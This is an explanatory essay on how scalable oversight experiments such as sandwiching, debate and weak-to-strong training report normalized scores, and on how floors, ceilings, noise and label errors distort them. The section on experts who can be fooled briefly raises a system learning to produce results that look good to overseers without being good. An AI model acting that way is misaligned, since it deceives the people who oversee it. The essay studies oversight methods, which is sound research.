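# Floors, ceilings and normalized scores in AI oversight experiments

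## How a result becomes a fraction of a gap

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Supervising a system means giving it labels, rewards or critiques, or deciding whether to accept its answers. Many experiments in the field measure how far an oversight method moved performance from a low reference point, the floor, towards a high one, the ceiling, and report the result as a fraction of the gap between them. A score of 0.5 means that the method closed half the gap. The score depends on the floor and ceiling as much as on the method, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

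### Stand-ins for the overseer

The situation that worries researchers is hard to reproduce in an experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. An experiment on that case would have no answer key, so researchers couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, and therefore couldn't tell good oversight from bad. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adds another obstacle, which is that no system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, but the experiment would still lack an answer key.

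Researchers therefore study a scaled-down version of the problem. They pick a task with known correct answers, the ground truth, and assign a weak supervisor, either a non-expert or a small model in place of a human. They then score the outcome against the ground truth. Using small models let Burns and colleagues pair any weak model with any strong one and repeat the experiment quickly, without recruiting people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also replaced human judges with language models to save time and money. However, a small model's mistakes may differ from those people will make when they supervise a superhuman system, and Burns and colleagues concede that a strong model may find it easier to avoid copying the small model's mistakes.

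Three experimental designs are common. One is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model (the weak supervisor) labels a set of examples and researchers train a larger model (the strong student) on those labels, including the mistakes. They then test whether the student does better than its supervisor and how close it comes to a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

In a sandwiching experiment, the model knows more about the task than the people in charge of it, but less than experts do. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Researchers use experts or an answer key only at the end, to check the result.

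Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them, in the hope that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. Experimenters compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the same judge's accuracy alone, or after a consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user weighing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Debate can also supply training signals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge gives a stronger model's answer a better reward label after hearing a debate about it.

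### From an accuracy to a score

All of these experiments can produce an accuracy score, but that score alone doesn't show how well the oversight worked. In one test by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot correctly answered 75.4% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Unaided people scored 57.2%, and the published estimate for experts was 90.0%. The chatbot's help would have added almost nothing if unaided people had scored 74%, and there would have been hardly any room left to improve if experts had scored only 76%.

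Write S for the result, F for the floor and C for the ceiling. The normalized score is then

P = (S − F) / (C − F)

and the denominator, C − F, is the gap. For the MMLU test P = (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8, or 0.55. Bowman and colleagues ran a second test, on questions about a long story with only five minutes to answer, where people with the chatbot reached nearly the same accuracy, 76.8%. But there the floor was 48.6% and the ceiling 93.5%, which gives 0.63. (The paper gives the accuracies and leaves the division to the reader.) In weak-to-strong work the weak supervisor's accuracy is the floor, the strong model's accuracy after training on ground truth is the ceiling, and P goes by the name of performance gap recovered, or PGR.

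A second reason to divide by the gap is that a system that starts low tends to gain more points for the same effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) makes this argument and divides each gain by the distance from the starting point to 100%. Doing so can reverse the ranking of two results. In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The gain is larger with four pixels, 37.0 points against 29.5, but slightly smaller as a share of the distance to 100%, 0.71 against 0.73. This formula doesn't establish whether 100% is a fair ceiling for a judge that sees six pixels.

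P does not depend on units, because adding the same constant to S, F and C, or multiplying all three by the same nonzero factor, leaves it unchanged. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) can therefore use errors in the PGR where others use accuracies, since the minus signs in the numerator and denominator cancel. A nonlinear change of scale, however, can alter P. For example, with a floor of 60%, a result of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, P is 0.5, but it drops to 0.45 if the accuracies are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of right answers over wrong ones.

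### Scores above 1, below 0 and undefined

Nothing in the formula keeps P between 0 and 1. The invented figures below, in percent, run through the cases.

| Case | F | C | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between floor and ceiling | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Result above the ceiling | 60 | 80 | 84 | 1.2 |
| Result below the floor | 60 | 80 | 55 | −0.25 |
| Ceiling equal to the floor | 70 | 70 | 73 | undefined |
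| Ceiling below the floor, result above both | 80 | 75 | 85 | −1 |
| Ceiling below the floor, result below both | 80 | 75 | 70 | 2 |

A score can exceed 1 because the ceiling is usually another measured result, not a true upper limit. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a mathematics experiment with a floor of 11.4% and a ceiling of 19.6%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training brought the student to 16.8%, a PGR of 66%, and the best variant reached 21.8%, a PGR of 127%. When the ceiling lies above the floor, a negative score means the method left the student or judge below the floor. Negative scores have no lower limit, and if the gap is small enough, even a slight loss produces a large negative score.

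When the ceiling equals the floor, there is no gap and the fraction is undefined. A ceiling below the floor is more misleading, because the division still gives a number, but with its meaning reversed. In the last two rows of the table, the better result gets −1 and the worse one gets 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the PGR as invalid in this situation and prints a dash. This happened on two of four tasks when Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, a model of about the same size. On those two tasks, the nominally weak Mistral-7B was the better model. Its ceilings, reported elsewhere in the paper where it is the strong model, are 0.902 and 0.898, compared with 0.891 and 0.865 for Llama3-8B.

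### How errors pass into the score

S, F and C are measurements, so each has an error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). If a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.4 percentage points.

To see what such errors do to P, rewrite the definition as S − (1 − P)F − PC = 0. This holds for the true values. Measured values miss zero by some amount, and if the three errors are independent, the variance of that amount is var(S) + (1 − P)² var(F) + P² var(C). Dividing by the gap turns a miss in this sum into an error in P, so that approximately

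var(P) ≈ [var(S) + (1 − P)² var(F) + P² var(C)] / (C − F)²

The same sum appears in Fieller's method, the classic way to put confidence limits on a ratio, with S − F as the numerator and C − F as the denominator. Franz (2007) explains the method for experimenters in *Ratios*. Error in the ceiling has little effect on a score near 0, and error in the floor has little effect on a score near 1. Above 1, error in the ceiling affects the score more than an equally large error in the result does.

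The size of the gap between floor and ceiling has the most effect on the standard error of P, the fraction of the gap that a result covers. With 1,000 questions for each measurement, a floor of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a result of 70% give a P of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.09. If the floor is 68% and the ceiling is 72%, the same result still gives a P of 0.5, but the standard error is 0.44.

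Even that figure is too optimistic. Franz explains that the confidence limits of a ratio are finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Here the gap is 1.95 standard errors wide, just short of the 1.96 that the usual 95% level requires, so Fieller's method gives a confidence set that includes every value. The approximation above always gives finite limits, which is a weakness when gaps are small. According to *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019), intervals of this type can contain the true value less often than they should even in fairly large samples, and the output doesn't show when this happens. Leaving out the experiments with infinite limits doesn't solve the problem, because, as Franz notes, the confidence level of those that remain can then be arbitrarily low.

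The accuracies for the student with a PGR of 127% move in steps of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. With that many questions and independent errors, the standard error of the PGR would be about 36 percentage points, so the true value could well be below 100%. The student was also the best of 20 variants, and picking the highest of many noisy results tends to favour those raised by chance.

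Assuming independence often overstates the error, however. Floor, ceiling and result usually come from the same test questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. Miller recommends computing differences question by question, so that this shared difficulty cancels. To do the same for P, one subtracts (1 − P) times the supervisor's mark and P times the ceiling model's mark from the student's mark on each question, then divides the standard error of the average by the gap. If the three accuracies have equal variances and every pair has the correlation r, the variance of P shrinks by the factor 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 would bring the 0.44 above down to 0.31, which is still large. Averaging over several answers to each question also reduces the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves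 half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and 1 to 2 points for paired comparisons that average over several answers.

Published error bars on a PGR do not always include the uncertainty in all three terms (the student's accuracy, the floor and the ceiling). *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042 for one student. With the ceiling of 0.898, these figures imply a floor of about 0.686 and a gap of 0.212. Dividing 0.009 by 0.212 gives 0.042, so the PGR's error bar matches the student's error alone, with the floor and ceiling treated as exact.

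### Averaging over several tasks

Researchers usually test more than one task and want a single score. Suppose that task A has a floor of 70, a ceiling of 72 and a result of 73, while task B has a floor of 60, a ceiling of 80 and a result of 64. The scores are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/20 = 0.2, and their mean is 0.85. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives 7/22, or 0.32. A reader would take 0.85 for near-complete success and 0.32 for modest success.

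Both calculations are correct. The mean of the scores weights tasks equally, while the pooled figure weights them by the size of their gaps, so task B counts ten times as much as task A in the pooled figure. The choice of calculation can change which method scores higher. A second method that reaches 71 on task A and 70 on task B scores 0.5 on each task, and so 0.5 by either calculation. It loses to the first method on the mean but beats it on the pooled figure.

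Equal weights can be justified when the tasks stand for different abilities and a narrow gap doesn't mean a task is unimportant. But the tasks with the narrowest gaps also have the noisiest scores, and the plain mean gives those scores as much weight as the rest. Raising the ceiling of task A from 72 to 74, a change well within the error of many tests, lowers the mean from 0.85 to 0.48 but the pooled figure only from 0.32 to 0.29. Adding more tasks does not necessarily fix this. In the extreme case Franz describes, the numerator and denominator vary normally and independently around zero, and the mean of any number of such ratios is no more informative than a single one. Burns and colleagues report the median over their language tasks, which one extreme score cannot change much. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* averages one student's PGRs against several weak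 models, which is also a mean of ratios with different gaps.

### Errors in the test labels

So far we have assumed that all the ground-truth labels are correct. In practice, test sets contain wrong labels, so we need to work out when they matter.

Take a task with two possible answers, and suppose that each test label is wrong with probability e, whatever the question and whatever the model predicts. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, define this kind of error formally, with e below one half. A model with true accuracy a gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when it is wrong and the label is wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

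a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

which is a straight line in a. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the corresponding line for error rates with any number of classes. Floor, result and ceiling all move along the same line. The constant e cancels in the differences S − F and C − F, the factor 1 − 2e cancels in the ratio, and P stays the same. With 5% wrong labels, true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% become 59%, 68% and 77% on average, and P is 9/18 where it was 10/20. The gap is narrower, though, so the score is somewhat noisier than before.

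This protection disappears when the experimenter sets the ceiling at 100% instead of measuring it. Label errors still shift the measured floor and result, but they no longer shift the ceiling. In the example, the score comes out as 9/41 = 0.22 instead of 10/40 = 0.25. Even a perfect model would agree with only 95% of the labels, so it would score (95 − 59)/(100 − 59) = 0.88 rather than 1. A ceiling from another source, such as a published estimate of expert accuracy, causes the same problem unless its labels have the same share of errors.

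All this assumes that the label errors are independent of the predictions, which may not hold. Uniform errors cannot change which of two models scores higher, except by chance in a small test. Yet *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which benchmarks with many wrong labels could lead practitioners to pick the worse model. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabels the ImageNet validation images, warns about newer benchmarks labelled by the same models they test, because a high score may then only reflect agreement with the annotating model.

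In a normalized score, the ceiling is the most likely source of the problem, because a model trained on ground-truth labels can learn the annotators' habitual mistakes and then be marked correct for repeating them on the test. Suppose that in the example above the ceiling model repeats all of the 5% of labels that are wrong, while the label errors remain independent of what the supervisor and the student predict. The ceiling model's true accuracy is still 80%, but its measured accuracy is 85% instead of 77%. The score falls from 0.5 to 9/26, or about 0.35, even though the student's performance hasn't changed.

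## Human experts as the ceiling: sandwiching experiments

In a sandwiching experiment, the ceiling is the performance of human experts. Researchers have seldom measured this themselves and have mostly used published figures, which may be based on different questions, time limits and answer keys from the rest of the experiment.

### The proposal and the criteria for a good project

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Her example was GPT-3, a language model trained on text that included a great deal of medicine. When someone asked it about a health problem, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might, so people could not get the full benefit of its abilities. Cotra wanted researchers to practise on this problem with existing models, before models know more than everyone. She suggested "sandwiching" a model between two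 groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, so that researchers could check whether they had succeeded. They would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one.

The experts take no part in training. Bowman and colleagues, who first tested the proposal, also rule out using anything that experts have already written. In the full design, the experts return at the end and compare the model aligned by the non-experts to one aligned under their own careful supervision. The ceiling is therefore what experts can get out of the model, which may differ a lot from what they score without it. It may be lower if the model lacks knowledge that no supervision can supply, or higher if an expert does better with the model than alone.

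Soon afterwards another researcher published criteria for choosing a sandwiching project. The task needs an aligned metric, which is a measure of success that tracks what people want, such as the judgement of experts. The model must be able to do better than the people who label its training data, and one way to check this is to train it directly on the aligned metric. There must also be headroom, meaning that baseline methods such as training on the labellers' feedback fall well short of the best possible result. They should fall short because the model has the wrong objective, not because it is incapable. In the most interesting cases, a larger model would do no better on the metric. In one possible project, labellers see only short snippets of a long document. The researcher rated it five out of five for its metric but two for headroom, because a model that simply answered the questions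 might already do about as well as possible.

Headroom is the gap between floor and ceiling. Because the model's shortfall must come from misalignment, not every ceiling is suitable. If experts score 90% but the model could reach only 80% under perfect supervision, better oversight cannot close the last ten points of the gap.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key in place of the experts. They acknowledge that without experts they could not easily measure the best performance an expert could get from the model.

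The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. One group answered MMLU exam questions without web search. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset also used in debate experiments. Its stories are about 5,000 words long and take 15 to 30 minutes to read, longer than the five minutes allowed. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained on human feedback to be helpful.

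Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the assistant anything, and could reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer twice. After each question they saw the correct answer. Showing the answers departs from the sandwiching rules, but it seems to have taught participants little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

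| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided people, vote of four | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published expert figure | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The votes weight each participant's answer by confidence. For the best prompting result, the model wrote 20 chains of reasoning per question, and a second model trained on human preferences picked which one to base the answer on. On MMLU, the prompt also contained five sample questions with answers.

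The table omits two participants, one from each group, who did far better unaided than the other four in their group. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62.6% and 56.7%. The exclusion makes sense given the design, but it shows that the floor depends on who counts as a non-expert. Hendrycks and colleagues, who built MMLU, report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. With that floor, the normalized score of a person with the model would be 0.74 instead of 0.55.

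Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the participants' confidence was justified, which was part of their goal. On MMLU, the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. When the vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Where the expert figures came from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU at 89.8% without having any experts answer the questions. They used the accuracy of 95th-percentile candidates on the exams that supplied the questions, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. The estimate describes top candidates each answering in their own subject, whereas every participant in the experiment had to answer questions in all subjects alone.

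The QuALITY figure does come from people who answered QuALITY questions, but they were crowdworkers. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave 367 questions on 20 passages to new annotators, with three annotators per question and no time limit. The majority vote matched the answer key 93.5% of the time. Other annotators had produced that key, also by majority vote. The researchers had already dropped about 12% of the original questions because no answer won a majority or because most annotators found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. The 93.5% therefore measures agreement between two panels of careful readers on questions where readers tend to agree.

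Neither ceiling comes from experts who answered the same questions under the same conditions as the participants. On QuALITY, the closest comparison is between the vote of the participants with the model, which scored 86.0%, and the vote of the untimed readers, which scored 93.5%. The participants had less time by design, because the experiment tests how far the model makes up for their not having read the story.

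### One result, several scores

The choice of floor also changes the score. The table below shows the scores the formula gives for the accuracies above, with the published expert figures kept as ceilings.

| Result | Floor: unaided people | Floor: model, plain question | Floor: model, best prompting | Floor: better of unaided people and best-prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, person with model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
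| MMLU, vote | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| QuALITY, person with model | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| QuALITY, vote | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With unaided people as the floor, a positive score supports the claim that the assistant helps people answer questions. People can get a positive score without any oversight by copying every answer from a better-informed model. With the model as the floor, the score measures what people add to the model, which is closer to a supervisor's purpose. The strictest floor is the better of the two, and a positive score then means that people and the model together outperform either alone. Bowman and colleagues make this last claim, and their data support it on both tasks, with a margin of about ten points for individuals.

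These values are uncertain, however. If we treat the ceiling as exact, the standard error of the 0.55 is about 0.07 when the four participants make independent mistakes, and about 0.15 when they get the same questions wrong. Comparing results question by question can't reduce this error, because the aided and unaided conditions used different questions.

A positive score on the strictest floor also doesn't show that people caught the model's mistakes. Suppose that participants know the answers to some MMLU questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the others, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they reach 75.6%, close to the observed 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, against an observed 76.8%, so participants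 seem to have done more than this on QuALITY. The calculation is crude, because people have partial knowledge and the questions they can't answer may be harder for the model too.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence when they reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. Correct MMLU answers followed shorter conversations than wrong ones, with an average of 4.5 turns against 5.6. The difference was larger in a replication (3.6 against 5.8) and absent on QuALITY. They suggest that people answered MMLU questions themselves when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because hard questions may simply lead to longer conversations. But if they are right, participants' advantage over the model will shrink as models come to know whatever the participants know. Bowman and colleagues' treatment of the improvement over the model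 as initial evidence of misalignment would also be weaker, because the additional correct answers might have come from what the participants knew.

### Experiments in which people knew less

Recchia and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on subjects where participants were unlikely to know the answers: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions with two options each, first alone and then after talking to a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Accuracy was 55% for people alone, 75% for the model alone and 71% for people with the model. With the answer key as a ceiling of 100%, the score is 0.36 when unaided people are the floor and −0.16 when the model alone is the floor. The second score is negative because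 participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The model was again right 75% of the time. Participants reached 74%, or 73% if they also had the model's suggestions for what to look up. Ten people who searched the web without any AI help also got 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. An "unaided" floor can therefore be 55% or 73% on similar material, depending on whether unaided people may use a search engine. Researching online also made participants more confident in the model's wrong answers, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title.

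A score below the model's own accuracy seems to be the usual outcome. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

One of the exceptions divides the work differently. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI system agreed with the reference labels on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. Humans then checked only the 280 sentences on which the AI system had low confidence, and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI system. Using the human answers for those sentences and the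 AI system's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This rose to 91.3% when the humans could also see the search results and evidence that the AI system had found, without its verdict, though the benefit of the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice. With a ceiling of 100%, an accuracy of 91.3% closes 0.29 of the gap above the AI system alone and 0.55 of the gap above the human vote. The reference labels came from high-quality human raters, so the ceiling is again agreement with other people.

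### What happened when models passed the experts

Sandwiching needs a model that does worse than the experts, and the best models no longer meet that condition on MMLU. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, accuracy rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists MMLU among the benchmarks on which leading models meet or exceed human performance.

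When the model is more accurate than the experts, a ceiling of 90% expert accuracy gives misleading scores. Suppose people work with a model that is right 92.4% of the time and lower the accuracy to 91%. With unaided people as the floor, the score is (91 − 57.2)/(90 − 57.2) = 1.03. With the model as the floor, it is (91 − 92.4)/(90 − 92.4) = 0.58. Both scores look like success, although the people made the answers worse.

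Raising the ceiling to 100% doesn't solve the problem, because some of MMLU's questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the test contains errors. In virology they found errors in 57% of the questions they analysed. If every error were a wrong label, a perfect candidate would score about 93.5%, and a model at 92.4% could gain little more except by repeating the mistakes in the key. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% for MMLU mathematics to 31% for a group of five subjects. However, the label on its chart suggests that these are shares of the 50 questions ranked most suspicious by a detection method, in which case they are a poor guide to the error rate of the whole test.

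The faulty labels also affect the older scores, because the expert figure comes from real exams with their own answer keys. If all of the 6.49% are wrong labels, spread at random, experts who answer 90% of questions correctly would match only about 84% of MMLU's key. Using 84% as the ceiling raises the score of 0.55 to 0.68.

### Harder tests and substitute experts

One response to saturation is a harder test on which experts' scores have been measured. Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly for this purpose. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes their hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear errors they later recognised. Skilled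 non-experts scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, which placed it between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires.

By April 2026, CodeSOTA listed Gemini 3 Pro at 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, beside a figure of about 65% for experts. With 34% as the floor and 65% as the ceiling, that would be a normalized score of 1.87, but the comparison mixes two sets of questions. Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so those experts scored 100% on it by construction. New experts would presumably score lower and new non-experts higher, because part of the difference in the original answers was luck. Measuring the gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond properly therefore requires people who had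 no part in selecting its questions.

Another response is to choose a task with no standard answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply what they call the sandwich protocol to planning a website. The model must turn a non-expert's idea for a site into a detailed requirements document. Their method breaks the plan into small decisions, and the non-expert chooses or ranks options for each one. They score the document by the share of intended requirements it satisfies.

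In the main experiment, on 37 test cases, one language model played the non-expert and another judged the documents. Language models had also written the target requirements from the contents of real websites. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the share of satisfied requirements rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a gain of 54%. The gain is 0.30 of the distance to a perfect document, or 0.17 if the floor is Google's command-line coding tool, which reached 0.464 without asking the user anything. Zhou and colleagues treat the expert's assessment as an approximate upper bound on what correct supervision could achieve. But no expert used the same model to write a document from the same idea, which is the ceiling the original design called for, so we don't know whether 1.0 is within reach.

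### Experts who can be fooled

Critics of Cotra's proposal objected that human judgement is a poor standard for this kind of work. They think the most likely failure is a system that learns to produce results that look good to people but are not good. If experts can be deceived in the same way as non-experts, they would approve these results, and the experiment would count the failure as a success. The objection is especially strong for questions of value. Doctors mostly agree on what makes medical advice good, but there is no such agreement on many of the matters that a very capable system might have to decide.

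The GPQA figures show that the worry also applies outside deception and ethics. Its experts failed to match the key on about a third of the questions in their own fields. If an experimenter used their answers as the key, a model that was right where they were wrong would be marked wrong. Readers agree so well on QuALITY partly because the researchers removed the questions on which they disagreed.

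Defenders reply that without some measurable standard, researchers couldn't tell which methods work. Cotra accepted that things that merely look good are a major problem. But the experts in a sandwiching experiment can be fallible and still expose methods that fool the participants, as long as they are harder to fool than the participants are. This works best if researchers consult the experts rarely, because adjusting a method until the experts approve may produce one that fools them too.

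I find the reply convincing for negative results and less so for positive ones.

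## A fine-tuned strong model as the ceiling: OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments

Expert accuracy is an awkward ceiling because the supervised model may be unable to reach it or may already have passed it. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, published in December 2023, Burns and colleagues instead used the strong model itself to set the ceiling. They trained a copy of it on correct labels and treated the copy's accuracy as full success. This method needs no experts and works for any task with an answer key. Its weakness is that it assumes one training run brings out everything the model can do.

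### Three training runs

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released.

For a language task, the researchers split the training examples in half. They fine-tuned a small model on one half, which means they continued its training on those examples with the correct labels. The small model is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on separate test questions is the floor. It then labeled the other half, giving each example a probability instead of a yes or no.

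Next they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They stopped training when the student agreed most with the supervisor on held-out examples. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its test accuracy is the ceiling. The PGR is calculated from the test accuracies of the supervisor, the student and this last model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three runs as the pipeline that later work adopted. In 2026, Anthropic set teams of AI agents to work on raising the PGR.

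Burns and colleagues ran this procedure in three settings. The first used 22 language datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. They converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so that guessing gives 50%. In the second, the model had to write the best first move for a chess puzzle. They trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 and used 5,000 for the test. The third was reward modeling, where a model sees a conversation with two possible replies and predicts which one a human labeller preferred. Developers use such models to train chatbots, and the data for this setting came from the training of ChatGPT.

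### Is the ceiling everything the model knows?

Burns and colleagues say the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". They reason that the model has already gained the relevant knowledge in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Fine-tuning then adds little knowledge and mainly directs the model to use the ability the task requires. Correct labels provide the clearest direction, so a copy trained on them should show the strong model's full ability on the task.

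As a rule of thumb, it is plausible to treat the fine-tuned strong model's score as a ceiling. But that score depends on how many examples the model sees, which of its weights the training changes, how fast they change and when the training stops, so another run might score higher. Later students have scored above 100%, which, apart from noise, could not happen if the ceiling were a maximum. One student in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* scored 120.5% on a mathematics benchmark.

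In the original paper, Burns and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. On a subset of the language tasks, with correct labels, fine-tuning averaged 82% and the probe 72%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels first and then trained a probe on correct ones, they got 78%. The same model therefore has three possible ceilings, depending on the method. If a hypothetical supervisor scored 62% and its student 70%, the PGR would be 0.8 with the probe's 72% as the ceiling and 0.4 with the fine-tuned model's 82%. Researchers would reject the probe's figure as the ceiling for a fine-tuned student only because they know that fine-tuning does better.

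Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that the ceiling is too low for another reason: the supervisor may know things the student doesn't. They trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. The students began at 75.1% on average and gained 7.4 points from weak labels, compared with 11.2 points from correct labels. Counting every question the supervisor got right as well raises the possible gain to 14.1 points. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above the untrained students. Subtracting this from each gain gives a PGR of 3.3/7.1 = 46% with the usual ceiling and 3.3/10 = 33% with the higher one.

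I think the higher ceiling is set too high. If the tasks have two possible answers, as in the original experiments, a supervisor that guessed at random would be right on half of the questions that the ceiling model got wrong. Counting those answers would raise the ceiling by nearly 7 points, while the real supervisors raised it by only 2.9. Some of their extra correct answers must have been luck, which no student could learn to reproduce on new questions.

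An experiment that started with no labels gives the usual ceiling some support. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model search for a set of labels that did not contradict each other and that it found easy to predict from one another. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels. It matched the accuracy of a model trained on correct labels at judging whether answers to questions about common misconceptions are true and whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. One would expect two such different procedures to produce the same accuracy if both had reached the limit of what the model knows. However, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that evaluations of such methods may be too optimistic because they used idealized datasets.

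In the study's third task, picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the model trained on its own labels clearly beat one trained on human labels. Each training example had a label from only one person, while the test labels came from a vote of four. Treating the ordinary training labels as ground truth would have set the ceiling too low. Reward modeling has the same risk because its ground truth consists of human preferences.

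The ceiling can also be too high as a measure of what the model knew beforehand. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem points to the sun. Training on correct labels could easily teach the rule. The ceiling model's accuracy would then include something it learned from the labels, so a student could fall short of it even while using everything it already knew.

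### Scores in the three settings

| Setting | PGR with ordinary training | Trend as the student grows | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (median) | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 to above 40% | Falls | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement | Extra language-model training |

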